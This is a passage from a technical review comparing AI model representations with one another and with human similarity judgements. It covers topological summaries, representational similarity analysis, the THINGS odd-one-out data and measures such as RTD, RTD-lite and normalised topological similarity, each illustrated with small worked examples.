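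The clusters may also reflect which images each network had trained on. Networks often separate the images they trained on more cleanly than new ones. The 50 percent network had trained on about 70 percent of the images in the comparison, and the 10 percent network on about 14 percent. The painting experiment avoids this problem because it embedded only test pictures.

### Language models

Both experiments used image models. A month later, Ashoff and Rodu (2026), in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, applied the same test to language models. They first tried to damage a model's concepts. They took example sentences for "break", "cut", "run", "play" and related words from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They embedded each word as it appeared in its sentence, so "break" in "he finally got his big break" could have a different embedding from "break" elsewhere. Then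 they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, on text that defined each of these words as "to go to an aquarium".

With stronger fine-tuning, the space of 284 words in context moved towards the equidistant baseline and away from the original model's space. The energy statistic detected mild adaptations for which the Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon distances showed no significant difference.

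For the paintings, the equidistant baseline could represent a model that treats every picture as a separate concept, but here it represents words that have lost their differences. The test cannot distinguish these cases because normalisation removes the overall size of a space, so words that are all 100 units apart become identical to words that are all 0.01 apart. A developer who sees a model drift towards this baseline would have to check the original distances to know which change has occurred.

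Ashoff and Rodu also followed OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes intermediate versions, through its layers and through training. Across the model's 16 layers, the structure moved away from the equidistant baseline, changing sharply in the early layers and smoothly after that. During pretraining, the long first stage on general text, the space drifted away from that of the untrained model, but unevenly from one saved version to the next. In the shorter second stage, the structure converged as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, fell to zero.

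Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) report different timing in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*. They fine-tuned four language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on helpful, harmless or mixed data, and found that most of the topological change came very early, peaking briefly and then stabilising rapidly. The two results concern different stages of training, so they don't conflict. When tracking training, neither paper compares a model with a human account of particular concepts, though OLMo's distance from the equidistant baseline shows whether it has some structure.

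In the sequel's last experiment, Ashoff and Rodu gave eight models 200 sentences with their translations for each of three language pairs: French–English, German–English and Hindi–English. They then compared the shape of each model's English embeddings with the shape of its embeddings for the other language. The two shapes generally matched better in models built to produce embeddings than in models built to generate translations, but the order of the models varied by language. Qwen3-Embedding did very well on German but may fall behind some of the generative models on French and Hindi.

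This comparison is much looser than the exact string matching Ashoff and Rodu liken it to. The test ignores which sentence is which, so a model could place every French sentence where the wrong English translation belongs and still get a perfect score. A comparison that used the correct pairs, which are known here, would catch the error.

### Repeat runs, new data and ontologies

Ashoff and Rodu's nearest equivalent to repeated training is the second stage of OLMo 2, which the Allen Institute ran three times before averaging the results into the final model. All three runs started from the same pretrained model, so their convergence is evidence about the end of training and doesn't show how much the space would vary if the model were retrained from scratch. There were also no repeat runs at the same settings for the adapted versions of CLIP and Llama or for the five shape networks.

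The experiments also do not show how much the scores depend on the items. Ashoff and Rodu varied the model but held the data fixed, so they did not test how much a new data set would change the energy statistic. Subsampling the same paintings does not answer this, because every subsample shares the collection's peculiarities. They note that answering it requires a substantially new data set from the same source. With real data, it is hard to be sure that the source is the same, and any difference in the source could be mistaken for a difference in the model.

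Neither paper tests a real ontology. The first proposes ontologies as baselines, but all its results use drawings or the equidistant arrangement. The sequel takes only example sentences from WordNet, although WordNet also records which concepts are kinds of others and could have served as a baseline.

### Families of human languages

In an earlier study, *The Shape of Word Embeddings*, Draganov and Skiena (2024) asked whether the shape of a language's vocabulary reflects the language's history. They took ready-made embeddings for 81 Indo-European languages, with 300 numbers per word, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words or word-like units in each. They then discarded the words, leaving 81 unlabelled clouds of points. They compared the shapes of these clouds with a family tree that experts had drawn up for other purposes, taken from Ethnologue, a standard catalogue of the world's languages.

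For each language they computed persistence diagrams for groups, loops and voids. They measured the distance between every two languages' diagrams and joined similar languages step by step into a tree. One of their distances approximates the Wasserstein distance between diagrams, which pairs up the points of two diagrams, as the bottleneck distance does, but adds up all the shifts instead of taking only the largest:

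W₁ = min over pairings of Σ ( |b − b′| + |d − d′| )

Suppose one diagram has H0 deaths at 1, 1.5 and 4 and another has them at 1.2, 1.5 and 3.8. The bottleneck distance between them is 0.2 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.4.

There was no single obvious way to carry out these steps, so Draganov and Skiena built 144 trees, one for each combination of three sets of languages (the 30 or 50 with the most Wikipedia articles, or all 81), two distances between words, three kinds of topological feature, four distances between diagrams and two tree-building methods. They scored each tree against Ethnologue's with six measures of similarity, for 864 comparisons in all. To estimate the scores expected by chance, they shuffled the language names on each tree 100,000 times and scored the shuffled trees too.

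In 484 of the 864 comparisons, the real tree was closer to Ethnologue's than at least 95 percent of the shuffled trees were. Chance alone would produce about 43 such results. The comparisons reuse the same embeddings, so these results are far from independent. Still, 57 comparisons passed at the 0.001 level, and in one the real tree was closer than all 100,000 shuffled trees. Draganov and Skiena got similar results when they kept the shape of Ethnologue's tree fixed and used the topological distances only to place the languages on it.

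Loops gave better trees on average than groups did, although Ashoff and Rodu base their main results on groups. With straight-line distances, voids produced some of the best trees, even though they were so short-lived that many analysts would have dismissed them as noise. The bottleneck distance did worst, probably because a single stray point can change it greatly. In the English data, one isolated fragment, "U-", distorted the H0 results.

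Draganov and Skiena call the signal real but somewhat weak, and say that their trees are not very precise. It is also unclear what produces the signal. They cite 2020 work by Vulić and colleagues, who argued that differences in shape between languages come mostly from too little data or training. Draganov and Skiena reply that, even if so, the link between these shortfalls and language history would be interesting. That reply is fair for their purposes, but the cause matters to anyone who wants to infer concept structure from shape. Related languages may have similar clouds because they have similar grammar or similar amounts of text online, rather than because their speakers organise concepts alike.

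More recent work recovers language families more clearly, but it does not rely on shape alone. In *Pretrained Multilingual Transformers Reveal Quantitative Distance Between Human Languages*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a translation model translate the same English sentences into 81 languages and compared how its attention spread over the English words. The resulting tree grouped most Indo-European languages together and separated the western, eastern and southern Slavic ones. It also reflected contact between neighbours, placing Finnish and Estonian closer to Lithuanian and Latvian than to Hungarian, their distant relative.

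*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) reports that in another translation model, NLLB-200, the correlation between embedding distance and difference in pronunciation is 0.65 within language subfamilies but only 0.10 across the branches of Indo-European. If embeddings mostly reflect close relationships between languages, that may help explain why trees built from them are better than chance but imprecise.

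### Five subject areas in one language model

A shape-only comparison is also useful when the items in one space have no natural counterparts in the other. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. No particular athlete corresponds to any particular city, so they compared the five domains using persistence diagrams.

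Each point in their clouds is a concept vector, which represents a parent concept such as "part of Asia". To get this vector, they estimated a linear map from the model's representation of a child, such as Japan, to its representation of the parent. They ran the map backwards from the parent, averaged the results over the parent's children and scaled the average to length 1. In most of the paper, they test whether such vectors can be used to predict and change the model's answers.

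For Llama 3.1 8B, the average Wasserstein distance was 1.88 between the diagrams of two domains and 4.87 between those of a domain and a control. The five controls were a set of random representations and four sets of nouns drawn from programming questions, business reviews, film reviews and a general collection of American English. Sakata and colleagues conclude that the model uses different regions of its space for different domains but organises them in similar ways.

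The controls don't rule out a simpler explanation, because the noun clouds were processed differently from the domain clouds. The nouns' representations came directly from one layer of the model, without the map, the averaging or, apparently, the scaling to length 1. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so every H0 death in the five domains is at most 2. If the nouns kept their original lengths, their H0 deaths could be on a very different scale, and the five domains would look alike even if their hierarchies had nothing in common.

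Differences in size could also matter, since the Wasserstein distance adds up shifts over all the points. Sakata and colleagues reduced this problem by giving each control the median number of points across the domains. A stricter control would assign the same children to parents at random and repeat the whole procedure. If the real hierarchies still resembled one another more than they resembled the scrambled ones, the resemblance would more likely be due to the hierarchy itself.

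## Comparing people's similarity judgements with a model's distances

The main objection to shape-only tests is that they cannot detect when a model has the right arrangement of points but the wrong items at some of them. Suppose a second model places cat at 0, car at 1, dog at 5 and truck at 6.5, so dog and car have swapped places. This model pairs cat with car and dog with truck, but its points occupy the same four positions as before, so the H0 deaths are still 1, 1.5 and 4. The landscape, the silhouette and any other summary that ignores the items' names also stay the same.

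Comparing the distances pair by pair does reveal the exchange:

| Pair | First model | Rank | Second model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| car–truck | 1.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 5 |
| dog–car | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| cat–car | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| dog–truck | 5.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| cat–truck | 6.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 |

Both models have the same six distances, but four of them belong to different pairs. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two lists agree in their order, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Here it is about −0.03, so knowing which pairs are close in one model barely helps to predict which are close in the other. If cat and dog change places instead, the animals stay together and the correlation is 0.89.

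### Representational similarity analysis

This pair-by-pair comparison is RSA. The researcher chooses a set of items, makes one table of distances from the model and another from people's judgements or a second model, and lists each pair once. The result is the correlation between the two lists. With m pairs and no ties, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ D² / (m(m² − 1))

where D is the difference between a pair's two ranks. In the table above, four pairs differ by 3 and two don't differ, so ρ = 1 − 216/210.

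Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, use ranks because judgements from different sources may be on different scales. The ordinary Pearson correlation ignores the unit of measurement but, unlike a rank correlation, is affected if one scale stretches large distances more than small ones.

RSA can also compare a model with the small ontology, in which cat–dog and car–truck are 2 apart and all other pairs are 4 apart. The first model scores 0.83 and the second −0.41. The first model can't reach 1 because the ontology has tied distances and the model has none. A shape-only test would give both models the same score.

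Researchers test an RSA result for significance by shuffling the item names in one table and recomputing the correlation. There are 24 ways to assign four names to the first model's points. In 8 of them the two animals are still a close pair and the correlation with the ontology is 0.83, while in the other 16 it is −0.41. The p-value is therefore 1/3, and four items are too few for a significant result. The persistence diagram is the same for all 24 assignments.

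In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman set out the idea behind RSA. They argued that a mental representation of a square need not itself be square, but that the relations between representations should match the relations between the things they represent, so that similar things have similar representations. They called this match a second-order isomorphism. They asked people to judge how similar the shapes of US states were, once from the states' names and once from their outlines, and the two sets of judgements agreed closely. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) credits RSA to a 2008 paper by Kriegeskorte and colleagues. RSA can correlate tables from behaviour, brain activity or neural networks.

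The objection to shape-only tests can be stated more formally using *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), which treats a model's embeddings as a table with one row per input and one column per coordinate. The paper lists six kinds of change that a similarity measure might reasonably ignore, such as rotating all the points or shifting them by the same amount. Each change applies one rule to every row and keeps the row attached to its input. Exchanging dog and car swaps two rows, which no measure in this tradition is meant to ignore.

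A measure can match the items and still be lenient, however. Some measures are invariant to every invertible linear transformation, including those that stretch the space by different amounts in different directions. Klabunde and colleagues relay the criticism that such measures treat nearly all spaces as equivalent when a model has more coordinates than there are inputs. Ashoff and Rodu's 64 test paintings, with 768 coordinates each, would be such a case. RSA on straight-line distances is stricter, because it is invariant only to rotations, reflections, shifts and changes of overall size.

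### Measuring people's concept structure

The most direct way to measure how people relate concepts is to have them rate the similarity of each pair of objects, for example from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). Researchers then average the ratings into a table. A faster method is to have participants arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones are close together, which gives many distances at once. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) describes one such data set, in which 20 people arranged 118 photographs, giving 6,903 pairs.

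Ratings become impractical for large collections, so the THINGS project uses an odd-one-out task for its 1,854 everyday objects. Participants look at photographs of three objects and pick the one least like the other two. In an example from *VICE* (2022), the objects are a suit, a flamingo and a car. A participant who thinks the suit and the car are most similar, perhaps because both are manufactured, would pick the flamingo.

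Whether people group two objects together depends on the third object. They group a cat with a dog when the third is a truck, but perhaps not when it is a wolf. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025) therefore defines the similarity of two images as the probability that people group them together, across many third images.

An early account of the data, *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), reports 1.45 million choices. The collection has since grown to 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. Even so, this is only 0.44 percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, and each pair of objects appears about eight times on average. Researchers fill the gaps by fitting a statistical model that gives each object a short list of numbers x. The similarity of two objects is s_ij = x_i · x_j, the sum of the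 products of their numbers, and the probability that people keep objects i and j together when the third object is k is

P(i, j) = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk))

If cat and dog have a similarity of 2 and each has a similarity of 0 to car, the formula predicts that 79 percent of people will pick car as the odd one out.

The human table is thus partly an estimate, but researchers can check it using 48 of the objects, for which they collected choices on every possible triplet. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) report a correlation of 0.9 between the similarities measured from these choices and the fitted ones in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*.

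A model's distances also imply odd-one-out choices, since the two closest items form the pair and the third is left out. The four-item example has four triplets. In each, the first model picks out the lone animal or the lone vehicle, as most people presumably would. The second model makes a different choice on all four. Random guessing would match the expected human choice a third of the time.

No model can match every human choice, because people disagree. If 70 percent of people pick the same object in a triplet, even the best predictor will match only 70 percent of their choices. The noise ceiling is the average of this limit over many triplets. *Human alignment of neural network representations* puts it at 67.22 percent for THINGS, and Muttenthaler and colleagues use 66.67 percent. A model that scores 60 percent is therefore only about 7 percentage points below the ceiling.

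### Vision models at three levels

Muttenthaler and colleagues wanted to know whether vision models agree with people equally well on fine and broad distinctions. They collected a new set of odd-one-out choices, called Levels, from 473 people. The three images in a triplet came from three different categories, from a single category, or two from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and each model was scored by the percentage of triplets on which it agreed with the majority. For comparison, the researchers measured how often one person agreed with the majority of the other four.

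| Images in the triplet | Original models (%) | One person with the others (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three categories | 36–57 | 62 | 66–69 |
| One category | 46–63 | 66 | 59–63 |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94 | 89 | Up to 93 |

The original models were worst at the broad distinctions, and one model, the image classifier ViT-B, did little better than chance. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. This is a realistic version of the dog and car swap. A shape-only test might miss this kind of error, because a model's clusters can be well separated even when lizards are in the wrong one.

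The human figures in this table are not ceilings for the models' scores. They measure how often one person agrees with a majority, whereas the models' scores measure how often a model agrees with a majority of five, which is easier to predict than an individual. Suppose each person independently gives the popular answer 70 percent of the time. A model that always gives that answer will agree with one person 70 percent of the time, but with an outright majority of five about 84 percent of the time. So the fine-tuned models' scores of 66 to 69 percent don't show that they have surpassed human agreement.

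The fine-tuning started from SigLIP, a model trained on images with captions. Its raw embeddings matched 44.24 percent of the THINGS choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues used human choices to learn a transformation, x′ = Wx + b, which mixes and reweights the coordinates of every embedding in the same way. This raised the match to 61.7 percent, close to the ceiling. They then used the transformed model to label ten million new triplets and trained the other models on those labels.

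Much of the human structure was already present in SigLIP's embeddings before the improvement, but other differences between images had too much influence on the raw distances. This problem can affect any method that starts from distances, so a poor RSA or topological score can mean that a distinction is present in the embeddings but has little effect on the distances.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two since-superseded Google models that handle both text and images. On Levels, they did about as well as the better original vision models, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the fine-tuned ones. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) likewise finds only modest agreement in a study of 162 vision models. It splits each model's dimensions into those that recur across models and those specific to that model.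 The recurring half matched 42 percent of human odd-one-out choices and the other half matched 37 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

### Distances and stated choices

Language models can also do the odd-one-out task if they are asked about three objects at a time. Du and colleagues gave the 4.7 million THINGS triplets to GPT-3.5 as written descriptions and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as images. They then fitted 66 numbers per object to each model's choices, as is done with people's choices. The fitted numbers predicted 56.7 percent of the GPT-3.5 choices not used in the fitting and 63.4 percent of Gemini's, compared with ceilings of 65.1 and 73.8 percent. These percentages measure how predictable each model's own choices are, not how well they agree with people's.

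Du and colleagues looked for counterparts to the 66 human dimensions in the models, and found strong correlations for 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's. People relied more on colour and shape, with separate dimensions for red, white and black, while the models had finer categories, such as vegetables or headwear. GPT-3.5 probably differed from people partly because it had only names and definitions, while they looked at photographs.

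For two open models, Du and colleagues could compare stated choices with distances between embeddings. They correlated both with the human similarity table for the 48 objects:

| Model | Stated choices | Embedding distances |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The models' answers about similarity and their embedding distances correlated at only 0.38 for Qwen2-VL and 0.55 for Llama. A model's answers can be much closer to people's than its embedding distances are, so a study that uses one cannot replace a study that uses the other.

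Studdiford and colleagues chose to compare 77 open models by their answers instead of their embeddings. They point out that there is no general way to know which part of a model holds its knowledge of concepts, so embeddings are hard to compare fairly across model families. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026) illustrates the problem for vision models. The layer that best matched human behaviour was the last one in all the convolutional networks, but a middle one in transformers trained on images with text.

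Each model in Studdiford and colleagues' study answered 35,000 questions about 128 objects from THINGS, such as whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. They turned the answers into a space of 30 dimensions, rotated, shifted and rescaled it to fit the human space as closely as possible, and calculated

R² = 1 − (squared error that remains) / (total variation in the human space)

This comparison is item-matched, because the error is the distance between each object's positions in the two spaces. RSA ranked the models almost identically to this error measure, with a correlation of at least 0.97 between the two.

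The best model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, reached an R² of 0.49. Studdiford and colleagues added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as a rough upper bound, but some open models beat it, so it's hard to tell how much of the remaining variation any model could explain. FastText, an older and far smaller system that gives each word one fixed embedding, also did notably well.

Training models to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of a good match. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.14 before this training and 0.46 after. Studdiford and colleagues conclude that the training brings a model's representations closer to people's. But a model that often fails to follow instructions gives noisy answers, which produce a poor map even if its internal distances are good. Scores on a test of instruction-following had a correlation of 0.68 with R², which is consistent with this explanation. Measuring the same models' embeddings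 before and after training would help show whether the training changes the representations or only makes the answers less noisy.

### When the items cannot be matched

Defenders of shape-only tests can reply that item-matched comparisons are often impossible. Klabunde and colleagues define measures of representational similarity as comparisons of two models on the same inputs. When the inputs differ, as in Sakata and colleagues' five subject areas, there are no pairs to correlate. The dots in Ashoff and Rodu's drawings can't be paired either, because they don't stand for particular paintings.

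Human judgements are also expensive to collect, whereas a developer can draw a structure of three clumps in a minute. Du and colleagues report that participants in THINGS earned 10 cents for every 20 choices, so the 5.5 million choices collected before quality checks would have cost about $27,600.

The reply is convincing for subject areas with no shared items, but less so for the paintings. Ashoff and Rodu knew who had painted each picture, so they could have made a table with a distance of 0 for two works by the same artist and 1 otherwise, and correlated it with the model's distances. For the morphing shapes, they could have used the number of steps between two images around the cycle. They could have made both tables without volunteers, and comparing the model's distances with either one would reveal items the model had put in the wrong place. The topological summaries would still add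 information that a single correlation does not record, such as the scales at which groups merge.

Ashoff and Rodu suggest, as future work, a labelled persistence diagram that keeps track of individual items. It would plot each feature in cylindrical coordinates, with the feature's birth as its distance from a central axis and its death as its height. Each item would have its own range of angles around the axis.

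This needs a change to work for H0. All H0 features have birth 0, so they would all lie on the axis, where the slices meet and the labels are lost. Using death as the distance from the axis and birth as the height would solve this.

Every merge involves two groups, so the diagram also needs a rule for deciding which item the merge belongs to. One option is to list the items in a fixed order, such as cat, dog, car, truck, and compare the earliest-listed member of each group. The merge then counts as the death of whichever of these two items comes later. In the first model, dog dies at 1, truck at 1.5 and car at 4. In the second, car dies at 1, truck at 1.5 and dog at 4, so the diagram now shows the exchange.

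The labelled diagram would still miss other errors. A third model with cat at 0, dog at 1, truck at 2.5 and car at 6.5 has exactly the same labelled deaths as the first, although it groups the truck with the animals. RSA distinguishes these two models, with a correlation of only 0.14. The labelled diagram misses the difference because it records when each item joins a group but not which group it joins. Recording the names at both ends of every link in the minimum spanning tree would fix this, because the named links and their lengths determine the groups at every scale.

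## Topological measures that keep track of which item is which

Naming the links of the minimum spanning tree lets a topological summary detect that dog and car have changed places, and researchers have developed several other methods that do the same. Each takes two distance tables for the same items, as RSA does, but focuses on how the items group instead of weighting every distance equally. The main studies compare networks with networks or brains with brains, and none of them tests a model against people's own account of the concepts.

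### Topological RSA

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, keep the correlation step of RSA but first flatten the smallest and largest distances. They distrust very small distances because measurement noise affects them most. They also expect very large distances to be uninformative about what a brain region or network layer does, because once two pictures are easy to tell apart, moving their representations further apart changes nothing. There are also many directions in which one item can be far from another, so large distances may vary between individuals for no functional reason.

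Their transformation has a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u:

- GT(d) = 0 if d ≤ l
- GT(d) = (d − l) / (u − l) if l < d < u
- GT(d) = 1 if d ≥ u

When l is zero and u is the largest distance, topological RSA is the same as plain RSA. As the two thresholds get closer together, the table becomes a yes-or-no record of which items are neighbours, or the set of links in a filtration at one scale. Topological RSA therefore covers a range of scales that the analyst chooses, whereas persistent homology covers all scales.

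With l = 2 and u = 4, the first model in the running example has a 0 for cat–dog and car–truck and a 1 for every other pair. The small ontology produces the same table, so the correlation between the two rises from 0.83 to 1. The second model, in which dog and car are swapped, has its zeros at cat–car and dog–truck, and its correlation with the ontology is −0.5.

To test whether flattening helps, Lin and Kriegeskorte used brain scans of 24 people who had looked at 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. They tried to identify which of eight visual regions one person's table came from by finding the closest average table from the other people. The best thresholds were the 40th and 65th percentiles, which flatten three-quarters of the distances to 0 or 1. However, settings close to plain RSA did about as well (p = 0.434). The only settings that did significantly worse were those that registered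 just the closest neighbours.

They repeated the test with ten copies of an image classifier, trained from different random starting points, and tried to identify layers instead of brain regions. With little noise, flattening again made no significant difference. When they added more noise to the distances, the settings near plain RSA did better, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about noise.

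Lin and Kriegeskorte's results suggest that most of the fine detail in a distance table is unnecessary for recognising a region or a layer, but they don't recommend replacing distances with topological summaries in general. They see a stronger case for their method when the hypothesis is topological. For example, a theory might predict that the brain represents the orientations of a line as a ring, without predicting the ring's proportions. Many different distance tables fit that theory, so plain RSA has no single table to test. With topological RSA, the researcher can write the theory as a graph of neighbours and correlate that graph with the measured distances, without choosing l and u.

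### Representation topology divergence

In *Representation Topology Divergence* (2022), Serguei Barannikov and colleagues compare two models at every scale. At each scale, their measure, RTD, forms the union of the two models' graphs, which links two items if either graph does. If the models group the items the same way, the union has the same groups as each model. Otherwise, the union joins groups that are still separate in one of the models. RTD takes the difference between the scale at which the union joins two groups and the scale at which a chosen model joins them, and adds up these differences. It also includes differences in when loops form.

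In the example, the first model links cat with dog at scale 1, and the second links cat with car at the same scale. The union therefore puts an animal and a vehicle in one group at scale 1, but the first model doesn't join animals to vehicles until scale 4. This gives a bar from 1 to 4. No other merge differs, so the groups contribute 3 to the score.

Two models' distances may be in different units, so users first divide each table by its 90th percentile. In this example the 90th percentile is 6 for both models, so the 3 becomes 0.5. Klabunde and colleagues describe the usual procedure for large data sets, which is to average the score over ten random subsets of 500 items. The score depends on which model is compared with the union, so users normally average the scores from both directions.

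*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used alternative that compares two tables of similarities between the same items. In *RTD-Lite*, Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025) tested RTD and CKA on a cloud of 300 points. They split the cloud into 2 to 12 clusters, placed the clusters around a circle and compared each arrangement with the original cloud. RTD moved steadily in one direction as the number of clusters rose, while CKA changed erratically. The test favours RTD because a topological measure should detect the number of clusters, so it doesn't show that RTD is better at finding the differences that matter in a real model.

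Ballester and colleagues list uses of RTD on real networks. The RTD between a network and its final version fell steadily during training, and RTD could also detect altered images. It correlated with how often trained models' predictions disagreed, though they want more experiments before drawing conclusions from this correlation.

### RTD-lite

RTD takes a lot of computation, mostly because of the loops. Tulchinskii and colleagues drop the loops and show that the remaining score is a difference between the lengths of two minimum spanning trees:

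RTD-lite(A, B) = L(A) − L(min(A, B))

L is the total length of a table's minimum spanning tree, and min(A, B) is a table with the shorter of the two distances for each pair of items.

The formula works because a tree's length also measures how long the groups stay apart as the scale grows. The first model has four groups up to scale 1, three up to 1.5 and two up to 4. Multiplying the number of groups beyond the first by the width of each range, then adding, gives 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 2.5 = 6.5, the length of its tree. Subtracting the length of the union's tree gives how much longer the groups stay apart in the first model than in the union.

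| Pair | First model | Second model | Shorter | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| car–truck | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| dog–car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| cat–car | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| dog–truck | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| cat–truck | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

With the shorter distances, the links cat–dog, cat–car and car–truck connect all four items with a total length of 3.5. RTD-lite is therefore 6.5 − 3.5 = 3, the same gap as before.

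RTD-lite also detects the error that the labelled persistence diagram missed. It gives a score of 2.5 between the first model and the third, which has cat at 0, dog at 1, truck at 2.5 and car at 6.5. A score of zero in one direction means only that no two groups merge sooner in B than in A. When both directions give zero, the two models have the same groups at every scale, though their other distances may differ.

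Tulchinskii and colleagues trained ten copies of an image classifier from different starting points and used each measure to match the layers of one copy to those of another. RTD and RTD-lite both found the right layer 98 percent of the time, barely more often than CKA at 96 percent. RTD-lite's larger advantage was speed. On 50,000 images, it took 3.75 minutes and CKA took 36, while RTD ran out of memory.

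In the cluster test, the RTD-lite score fell as the number of clusters rose, so anyone using it to rank these arrangements by number of clusters would get the order backwards. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that the score fell because many clusters around a circle start to resemble a single cluster again.

### The symmetric version

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, trace this failure to the use of the union alone. Their symmetric version also uses the intersection, which links two items only when both models do:

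SRTD-lite(A, B) = L(max(A, B)) − L(min(A, B))

With the longer distances in the table above, the shortest tree joins dog and car with a link of 4, then adds cat with a link of 5 and truck with a link of 5.5. Its length is 14.5, so the symmetric score is 14.5 − 3.5 = 11. Exchanging A and B does not change the score, so there is no direction to choose. On the cluster test, the score rose with the number of clusters, as it should.

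Because the score is still a sum of gaps, it tends to grow with the number of items and depends on how the user rescales the distances. Wang and Hu also argue that a few very long bars can dominate the total. This happened with one set of 1,000 sentences, but not in their more detailed example, where two language models answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. There, the three longest bars together contributed only 1.8 of the total of 80.

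That example shows a more serious fault. One of the two models, a version of DeepSeek-R1, was made by further training the other, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Two unrelated models, from the InternLM and Mistral families, had a total of only 47, so by the totals they were closer than the related pair.

The individual bars may be more useful than the total, since each one is tied to particular items. The longest bar for DeepSeek and Qwen came from two questions with identical answers, about which relatives a person may not marry in Canada and in the UK. Someone checking a model against a curated baseline could use such bars to find the concepts the model had misplaced.

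### Comparing the order of merges

Wang and Hu return to ranks to get a score that doesn't depend on units or grow with the number of items. Their normalised topological similarity (NTS) finds the minimum spanning tree of each model and collects every pair of items linked in at least one tree. It then calculates Spearman's rank correlation over these pairs. NTS-E ranks the pairs by distance, while NTS-M ranks them by merge time, the scale at which the two items first share a group. NTS-E is stricter, because a perfect NTS-E guarantees a perfect NTS-M but not the reverse.

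For the two models in the table, the trees together use every pair except cat–truck. NTS-E is −0.8 and NTS-M is −0.625, compared with −0.03 for plain RSA on all six pairs. Leaving out cat–truck makes so much difference because cat–truck is the longest distance in both models, and this agreement raises the RSA score.

NTS ranges from −1 to 1, and unrelated models would tend to score below 0. With 1,000 items, the trees of two unrelated models would share about two links. Most links would be short in the model whose tree they came from and of ordinary length in the other, which pushes the correlation below zero. If, in each model, all the links from its own tree were shorter than all the links from the other tree, the score would be about −0.75. An NTS of 0 could therefore indicate some agreement, so users need to know what score to expect by chance.

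Wang and Hu tested NTS on ten small image classifiers, comparing the layers of all 45 pairs. Neighbouring layers scored as most similar under NTS, as they did under CKA. The symmetric RTD-lite gave an irregular pattern, in which an early layer could score as closer to the last layer than a middle layer did. All the topological measures, but not CKA or RSA, showed a sharp change at the final pooling layer, where the network condenses its local features into a global summary.

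Another comparison used 17 language models and 1,000 questions. Most CKA scores between models outside the Llama family were above 0.8, which made it hard to tell one family from another. NTS scores were more spread out. The DeepSeek model and its Qwen parent were also very similar by NTS-E, but their CKA score was surprisingly low.

This is encouraging, but Wang and Hu made two choices that help NTS. They used the sixth layer because it separated the models best, and they standardised each coordinate of the embeddings first. Without standardisation, the NTS scores were surprisingly low, especially for the Llama models. Ranks remove the effect of overall scale, but not that of a few coordinates with unusually large values.

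### Comparing only the links

NTS still uses distances to put the pairs in order. You and colleagues discard them and ask only which items each model links together. Their local measure, mutual nearest neighbours, is the average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that two models X and Y have in common:

S_local = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

N_X(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i in model X, and n is the number of items. Their global measure, H0 skeleton overlap, is the share of minimum spanning tree links that the models have in common:

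S_global = |T_X ∩ T_Y| / (n − 1)

T_X is the set of named links in model X's tree. In the first model, cat and dog are each other's nearest neighbours, as are car and truck. In the second, cat pairs with car and dog with truck, so the local score with k = 1 is 0. The trees share one of their three links, dog–car, so the global score is 1/3.

The overlap of one third is not evidence of agreement. A tree on four items uses half of all the pairs, so assigning names at random would give an average overlap of 1/2. This problem fades as the number of items grows, because random naming of n items gives an average overlap of 2/n, or about 0.2 percent for 1,024 items.

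The scores stay the same under any change to the distances that preserves their order, such as squaring them or multiplying them all by ten. Analysts therefore don't need to put the two models on a common scale. But the scores also discard useful information about the lengths of the links. The third model, which puts the truck with the animals, shares two of three links with the first and scores 2/3. One of these shared links is car–truck, which has length 1.5 in the first model and 4 in the third. Only the length shows that the third model keeps car and truck apart.

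You and colleagues therefore add a version that gives each shared link a weight according to how well its two lengths agree, after dividing each table by its 90th percentile. Their formula is equivalent to

weight = (shorter length / longer length)^(1/τ)

At τ = 1, the car–truck link above has a weight of 1.5/4 = 0.375. Smaller values of τ demand much closer agreement.

### Results for vision and language models

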